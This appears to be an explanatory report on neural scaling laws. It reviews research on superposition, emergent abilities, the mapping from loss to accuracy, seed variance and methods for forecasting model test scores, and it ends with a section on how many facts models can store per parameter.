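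Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this interference is an important cause of the scaling laws. When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, which is about 1/m. At a width of m = 1,000, the overlap is about 0.03 and its square is 0.001. Doubling the width halves the squared overlap, and so halves the loss caused by interference.

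They tested this on small networks that had to compress up to 10,240 features into a much shorter list of m numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting a training setting. Networks with little overlap stored the most common features and dropped the rest, as in the quantization model, and their loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Networks with a lot of overlap stored every feature imprecisely, and their loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns, except when a few features were far more common than the rest.

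The team then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, the squared overlaps fell roughly as one over the width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as one over the width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that these measurements support one interpretation of the last layer but don't establish what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would be to change the width or the feature frequencies and see whether interference predicts the new loss.

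Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a follow-up from 2026, adds terms for the number of layers and the length of training:

L = L₀ + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3)

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, ℓ is the number of layers, and τ is the training time, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The layer term has this form because similar layers average out each other's errors. In a fit to about 200 of the runs recovered from Hoffmann's data, the exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for layers and 0.30 for tokens, near the predicted values of 1, 1 and 1/3. The fit's average error was 0.4%.

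A model has about 12 × m² × ℓ parameters. Halving that number while keeping the model's proportions makes the model 21% narrower and 21% shallower, which raises both size penalties by 26%. The Chinchilla formula gives 27% for the same change. That is a good match for a theory that derives its exponents from the architecture, although its coefficients are still fitted.

Liu argues that linear models, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, do learn features in order of frequency when training minimizes the squared error. Such a model has room for only a limited number of features, but a language model can store all of them at once in superposition, which means that they overlap. On this account, halving a language model removes no feature, but makes every feature a little less distinct. Single abilities should then weaken gradually, unless the ability or its test depends on a threshold.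 Most of Pythia's token losses improved at several sizes, which fits this account at least as well as it fits the idea of discrete skills. Both mechanisms could also coexist, since a model might store its features in superposition and still learn some procedures all at once.

### How scores magnify small changes

Scores can jump even if every ability improves gradually. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰⁰. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.97 raises that chance from 0.6% to 4.8%.

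The number of steps a model can complete without error half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its chance of getting each step right and ln is the natural logarithm. When errors are rare, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
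|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 4.8% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 95% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.99 to 0.995 looks almost unchanged on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks twice as long with the same success rate. Small differences in loss can matter for the same reason. Halving Chinchilla's parameters raises its loss by 0.022 nats per token. If the loss rose by that much on every token of a 100-token answer, the probability of producing exactly that answer would fall by a factor of about nine. This is only an illustration, because most answers don't have to match word for word and the rise on any particular answer may be far from the average.

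*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this arithmetic describes real models. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so failures on long sequences had to come from errors in carrying out the steps.

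Sinha and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without intermediate reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains from size didn't appear to shrink within the tested range, though the researchers declined to fit a scaling law to so few sizes, at most four per family.

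The models also failed much sooner than the formula predicts from their first-step accuracy. A model that was right 99% of the time at every step would take 69 turns to fall below 50%, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, did so within 15. Its accuracy on individual steps dropped as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced earlier answers in the conversation history with correct or incorrect ones. More mistakes in the history led to more mistakes at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long but correct history, but earlier mistakes still affected even models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

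Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. With a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. A forecast of performance on long tasks therefore needs to account for whether the model reasons before answering, as well as for its size. Unlike in this task, a model doing real tasks can often notice an error and fix it, which the formula assumes never happens.

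### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters, and it needed 175 billion for problems with four or five digits.

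Another of their examples shows how such a threshold can mislead people. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without a major architectural change of the kind they had suggested.

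Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers rose steadily with size while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue, and because it couldn't be used to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

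*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the metric creates the jump. If the loss per token falls smoothly with size, so does the error rate per token. But when a metric requires all L tokens of an answer to be right, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the power L, which stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. A small test set makes the jump look sharper, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. Large gaps between the model sizes tested also make it look sharper.

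"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the jumps come from the scoring method, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped when an answer counted only if it was entirely right, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original score. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the cases that Wei and others had labelled emergent used one of two all-or-nothing scores. To judge whether that figure is unusually high, we would need to know what share of all BIG-Bench results use those scores.

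This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a user would see a model go from useless to useful over a narrow range of sizes. And a score that looks smooth once all the results are in doesn't necessarily help a forecaster who has results only from small models. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

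Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in the two languages, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

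For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability assigned to the correct option, a continuous measure, and the turning point remained. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Its results were less clear because it was already improving before the turning point. Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean that a model is better at the task. Performance also climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends there rather than jumping.

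Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores in this experiment. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in an artificial recall task, where abilities appeared at nearly the same loss in all but the smallest model. The number of parameters a model needs to reach a loss threshold depends on how much text it is trained on. Halving a model's size could raise its loss above the threshold, and training the smaller model on more text could lower it below the threshold again. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens in Du's experiment.

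Part of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey competing definitions and prefer one that requires a new mechanism inside the model, not just a jump in benchmark scores. Under that definition, a steep curve neither proves nor rules out emergence. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues list have not been tested against it.

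### From loss to accuracy on multiple-choice questions

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from compute, even though each answer can be a single letter and there are no long chains of steps. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through each step of the calculation, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

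The calculation of accuracy on a multiple-choice question starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability. Dividing that by the total probability of all the available answers gives the correct answer's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise. The Brier score can replace accuracy in the last step.

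For every question, the researchers measured how closely each quantity tracked training compute across the models in a family. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the quantity always rises with compute. The table shows the results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

| Quantity | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
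| Log-probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Correct answer's share among those offered | About 40% |
| Brier score | Little further change |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

Most of the loss in predictability occurs when the calculation includes the wrong answers. The made-up probabilities below show how a larger model can assign a higher probability to the correct answer and still get the question wrong.

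| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Right |
| Larger | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer five times as much probability as the smaller one does, so its loss on that answer is much lower. But it gives one wrong answer even more probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers usually both rise as compute increases. For a given probability of the correct answer, though, the probability of the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

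The probability a model gives the correct answer often isn't enough to determine its score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly, since each wrong answer then has 0.2, but it gets the question wrong if all 0.6 goes to one wrong answer. These effects don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong answers changes the score only if it moves one of them above or below the correct answer.

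This complicates the 2023 paper's argument, which had the same lead author. A continuous measure such as the Brier score can remove an apparent jump, but it doesn't restore the close relationship with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. To predict accuracy properly, a researcher would have to forecast how the probability of every wrong answer changes on every question. The correlation between the probabilities of right and wrong answers suggests this may be possible, but the 2024 paper leaves it to later work.

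### The same model trained many times

Training involves chance, but all of these accounts treat a model of a given size as having one level of ability. A number called the random seed sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. Developers usually train only one model at each size, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

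In one experiment, researchers trained 200 copies of a model at each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that usually got the longer sums right and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at one size. The share of copies scoring above 20% rose more gradually, except for a sudden increase when the models went from two layers to three and the skill first became learnable.

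Whether an ability seems to jump can therefore depend on luck. If one model falls in the low group and the next larger one in the high group, a plot of the two shows a breakthrough. On a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds produced a sharp jump and others steady improvement. The average score fell over some ranges of size because fewer copies succeeded, although the successful copies did not get worse.

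Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team randomized part of the last layers of finished Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around that level or higher. With more than 20% exam questions, all copies of the smaller model did too. A halved or smaller model near such a threshold may therefore need only somewhat more training data relevant to the task to cross it.

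The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The copies' ordinary training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster, which shows that models with nearly the same average loss can differ in whether they have learned a particular skill. Michaud and colleagues had noted that the abrupt changes they saw on single tokens might be random variation, and that repeated training runs would help to check this. The experiments with the copies suggest that some skills are all-or-nothing in a given model, even though the chance of learning them changes gradually with size.

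It isn't clear how far this extends to the largest models. The addition models were tiny, and the language models began from nearly complete copies of the same network, so their differences may not resemble those between models trained from scratch. For an ability near its threshold, though, a forecast for a single training run should give a probability of success. One small model's failure is also poor evidence that models of its size are too small to learn the ability.

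## How well do formulas predict a larger model's test scores?

On many tests, researchers can predict a larger model's score to within about two to five percentage points, using only models that took far less compute to train. This usually works only if the smaller models do better than guessing, and on some tests the predictions are off by much more. Nearly all of these results are backtests, meaning the researchers could check the larger model's score while still choosing the method.

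### From loss to accuracy in two steps

The most common method predicts a loss, then converts it into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this method on two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

The loss in the first step is a task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer to each test question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For example, a question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, describes a woman trying to bathe a dog and offers four possible continuations. The task loss depends only on how well the model predicts the correct one. Bhagia and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula could predict the task loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens,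 with different constants for each test.

The second step uses an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, a + b is the highest score it can reach, and L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises.

The table uses a made-up curve for a four-option multiple-choice test, with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 0.8 and k = −10. The last column gives the error in predicted accuracy if the loss predicted in the first step is 3% too high.

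| True task loss | Accuracy | Error from a 3% error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% | −0.4 points |
| 1.0 | 34% | −2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 45% | −3.7 points |
| 0.8 | 63% | −4.5 points |
| 0.7 | 80% | −3.2 points |

The same error in the loss changes the predicted score about ten times as much in the middle of the curve as near the bottom. Small models are often near the bottom, where their scores are of little use for predicting how steep the curve will become.

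To find the constants, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same kind of architecture and training data as the two large ones. They trained each of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the 16 models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute for the two large models. For the second step, they also used versions of the small models saved during training, which gave about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy so that the curve would still make sense for tests on which the small models did badly.

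The next table shows the errors as percentages of the true value. The second step's error is measured using the large model's actual task loss, so it excludes error from the first step.

| Test | Step 1 only, 7B | Step 2 only, 7B | Both steps, 7B | Both steps, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
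| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. On the first four tests, it was under two points for both models. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the errors of the two steps seem to have partly cancelled out on Social IQa, though they added up on ARC-Challenge.

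Prediction errors tended to be larger on tests where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated more between its last ten saved versions (correlation 0.82). A developer can measure this fluctuation before paying for the large run, which gives some warning of which tests are likely to be hard to predict.

The method also depends on how the test is given. In this study, a model's answer was the option whose full text had the lowest loss. Larger models are usually given all the options and reply with a letter, but models with fewer than several billion parameters can't do this reliably. Bhagia and colleagues left a full treatment of that format to later work.

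Bhagia and colleagues note that Meta had already used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024, though only for ARC-Challenge. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used a different approach for GPT-4 in 2023, extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate on HumanEval programming problems from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute. The average followed a smooth curve, but OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

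### Averages and single tests

An average over many tests is easier to predict than the score on any one of them. The clearest evidence is in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They fitted one curve that predicts loss and another that converts loss into the average error rate over 17 tests. Then they predicted the results of 6.9-billion-parameter models from runs that used about 20 times less compute.

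The table shows how far the predicted error rates were from the actual ones, as a percentage of the actual rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If a formula predicts scores that are too high on some tests and too low on others, the errors partly cancel in the average. With 17 independent errors of about 5 points each, the average would typically be off by only 1.2 points. Real errors aren't fully independent, because the predicted scores all depend on the same predicted loss.

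The error rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit. They concluded that predicting test scores takes larger training runs than predicting loss does.

An earlier backtest, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), also found that overall scores were easier to predict than scores on single tasks. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Extrapolating overall BIG-Bench and MMLU scores over a tenfold increase in compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points. The error was below 10% for more than half of the individual tasks, but far larger for a few.

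An average is of limited use to someone who cares about one particular ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the data from Gadre's team and plotted each of the 46 available tasks separately. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

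- **Inverse:** scores get worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improve, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** scores have no clear relationship with the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise steeply.

The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for today's methods. Breakthrough tasks count as irregular here because they don't fit a straight line, but the sigmoid in the two-step method is designed to fit their shape. Gadre's models were also small, and on many of the 46 tasks they scored close to chance, where no trend would be visible. Gadre and colleagues had limited their average to 17 tasks on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance. Still, a developer with only small models can't easily tell a breakthrough task from one with no trend before the scores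 start to rise.

The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. They made the comparison twice with the same models and scores, changing only the text used to measure loss. At the same loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

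Trends don't always carry over to another team's models. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the data from Gadre's team but improved smoothly in a second project, which used a different architecture and more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project found no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Failure to find a scaling law can therefore result from the choice of models as well as from the ability being tested.

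### Predicting from compute, other scores or early training

The two-step method has two chances to go wrong, so Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tried to predict accuracy directly from training compute C. They keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed and use the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and A and α differ from test to test. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Although the right-hand side is a simple power law, accuracy itself follows an S-shaped curve.

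Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 70%. Halving both its parameters and its training tokens cuts the compute to a quarter. This multiplies −ln Q by 4^0.2, or 1.32, and the score falls to 62%. A score of 95% would fall only to 93.5%, so the same reduction can lower the score much more on a hard test than on an easy one.

The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 tests, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K. In a separate comparison on their data, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

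Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. The two teams used different formulas, but how far they extrapolated probably matters too. The large OLMo models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. Krajewski's team extrapolated much less far and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The direct formula seems better for short extrapolations from models that can already do the task, but Krajewski's results don't show how well it would work over a hundredfold gap in compute.

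Formulas can also start from models' scores on standard tests instead of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight such tests. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. One combination, which works like a general ability score, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

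Within each family, the general score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the lines differed between families. Parameter counts are especially misleading across families. In the collected data, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM scores 31% on MMLU, while the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scores 58%.

Ruan and colleagues next fitted sigmoids that predict a new task from the three combined scores. They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, all of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The combined scores predicted performance on these tasks much better than training compute or model size did. In a similar test on two sets of agent tasks, which take many rounds of actions, the method accurately predicted GPT-4's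 results from those of models that did much worse.

This approach predicts a new model's scores on some tests from its scores on standard tests. To forecast scores for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to extrapolate its standard test scores from other models in its family, which adds another source of error.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on the records of 144 training runs to learn how scores usually improve. NeuNeu takes a model's test scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. It also gives a range for each prediction, and the ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

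NeuNeu, a neural network, had an average error of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid that converts loss into accuracy. The sigmoid was given the true future loss, but NeuNeu had the large advantage of being given the model's earlier scores, which the sigmoid was not. A version of NeuNeu without any loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, though its training examples all came from models with about a billion or fewer.

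Developers can use NeuNeu early in a training run to judge whether the run is worth finishing, but predicting how a model half the size would perform requires starting to train that model too.

### Giving small models hints

All of these methods struggle when every small model scores close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. Researchers have tried to get around this by sampling thousands of answers until one is right, or by training the small models on examples of the task. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead make the test easier by giving the model part of the solution. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. They provide hints in three ways:

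- **Truncation:** the model sees the beginning of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- **Masking:** the model sees the whole solution with some words hidden. At H = 0.3 a random 70% of the words are hidden.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps choose every token. The method adds H times the teacher's raw score for each possible token to the small model's own score.

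For truncation and masking, the researchers remove the final answer from the solution so that the model can't simply copy it.

They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. This lets them fit a single formula to both. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute or of the parameter count. The full version adds a minimum and a maximum score.

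The table shows how this works with made-up values of β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −47.

| Training compute | No hint (H = 0) | Half (H = 0.5) | Full (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.1% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²² FLOPs | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A developer with only the two smallest models would see scores of 0.1% and 0.7% on the original test. With a few hundred questions, these are hard to tell apart from zero. The hinted scores are much easier to measure, and they determine all three constants. The developer can then set H to zero and calculate that the largest model will score 27%. In this example, a full hint raises the score as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. Halving both the largest model's parameters and its training tokens would lower its unhinted score from 27% to about 10%.

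The team tested logit mixing on Marin's Delphi models, using the GSM8K benchmark. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scores 25.9%. A forecast using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs was within 3 points of that score. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs were included.

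The researchers also applied truncation and masking to families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, this time measuring scale by parameter count. The tests were AIME, a mathematics competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The ordinary sigmoid sometimes failed completely. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on AIME, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

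That comparison favours hints because the main results leave out the cases where an ordinary curve is most likely to work, which are those in which every model in a family scored above zero on the original test. On Delphi, masking alone gave long-range forecasts that were much too low, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. Their average did well partly because the errors happened to go in opposite directions.

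Chance differences between training runs also affect the accuracy of predictions. The team had three copies of the Delphi models at each compute level below the largest, trained with different random seeds. When the copies were averaged, logit mixing missed by 3.3 points on average across nine choices of which small models to include. With a single copy at each level, the average error was 10.2 points. Most developers train only one model of each size, so they should expect an error closer to 10.2 points unless they repeat their training runs.

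The greatest limitation is that someone must already know how to solve the problems. GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For the other tests, the researchers had to get solutions from frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and they kept only questions for which they could get a correct solution. Logit mixing also needs a teacher model that splits text into the same tokens as the small model. Hints can help predict when a developer's next model will gain an ability that other models or people already have, but not when a model will solve a problem that nobody has solved yet.

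### Which results are real forecasts?

For each method, the table lists the largest gap in compute between the largest run used in the fit and a run being predicted. For NeuNeu, the gap is between the first fifth of a run and the end of that run.

| Source | What it predicted | Gap in compute | Typical error | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Programming problems | About 1,000 times | No comparable figure | Forecast, published with the result |
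| Epoch AI | Overall benchmark scores | 10 times | 6 points | Backtest |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tests | About 20 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate | Backtest |
| Ruan and colleagues | Single tasks, from other scores | At least 75 times in the backtest and 450 times in the forecast | No comparable figure | Backtest and preregistered forecast |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight single tests | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points | Backtest |
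| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 single tests | 6.7 times | 2.0 points | Backtest |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks, later in the same run | 5 times | 2.0 points | Backtest |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K, with logit mixing | 1,000 times | Within 3 points | Backtest |

Only Ruan and colleagues preregistered their predictions. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The curves remained accurate. This is good evidence that the relationship between test scores is stable, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could have predicted those scores from the models' sizes. OpenAI made its forecast across a large gap in scale, but it published the prediction and the result together.

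Backtests are still informative, especially when researchers keep the larger models out of the fit. However, they let researchers make many choices after seeing the results that a forecaster would have to make in advance. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because the results were noisy, Gadre and colleagues chose 17 of 46, and Krajewski's team set a minimum score. Each decision is reasonable, but each probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be for a new test and a model not yet trained.

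### Are the errors smaller than the effect of doubling?

An error of two to four points is often at least as large as the change in score from doubling a model's size. Meta's original Llama family from 2023 allows a fairly clean comparison because it contains two pairs of models in which one has about twice as many parameters as the other but was trained on the same number of tokens. Ruan and colleagues collected these scores.

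| Test | 6.7 to 13 billion parameters | 32.5 to 65.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7% to 47.6% | 58.5% to 63.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.9% to 56.1% | 61.4% to 63.5% |
| Winogrande | 71.4% to 76.2% | 80.0% to 82.6% |
| HellaSwag | 77.8% to 80.9% | 84.7% to 86.1% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% to 15.9% | 20.7% to 23.2% |

For the larger pair, doubling adds between 1.4 and 5.5 points. A forecast typically off by four points could easily miss an improvement of that size, or predict one twice as large. Errors common to both models would cancel out, but none of these studies measured how much.

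Predicting how halving an existing model would affect its scores should be easier than predicting a larger model's scores. The half-sized model lies between the small models and the full-sized one, so the developer can fit the curve to points on both sides. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its average error was 0.9 points on the runs used in the fit and 1.8 points on other runs, which had more compute or far more tokens per parameter. An error of 0.9 points would be small enough to detect every difference in the table, but the error for a new model within the fitted range would probably be somewhat larger.

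## Does size affect knowledge and reasoning equally?

A model's size limits its recall of facts more than its ability to reason. Across open models, doubling the total number of parameters adds about five percentage points to scores on a test of factual recall, and recent models recall hardly more than older ones of the same size. On hard science questions, however, scores at a given size have risen by about two points a month. Developers can therefore make up for a smaller size with better training much more easily on reasoning questions than on factual recall.

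### How many facts fit into a parameter

A model can work out 17 × 24 from a general procedure, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely options, so storing a birth date that is equally likely to be any of 67,200 dates takes about 16 bits.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many bits a model can hold by training it on up to 20 million biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Nearly all of these details were random, so a model could not infer them. Storing one person's details takes about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy on these facts to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided that number by the model's parameter count.

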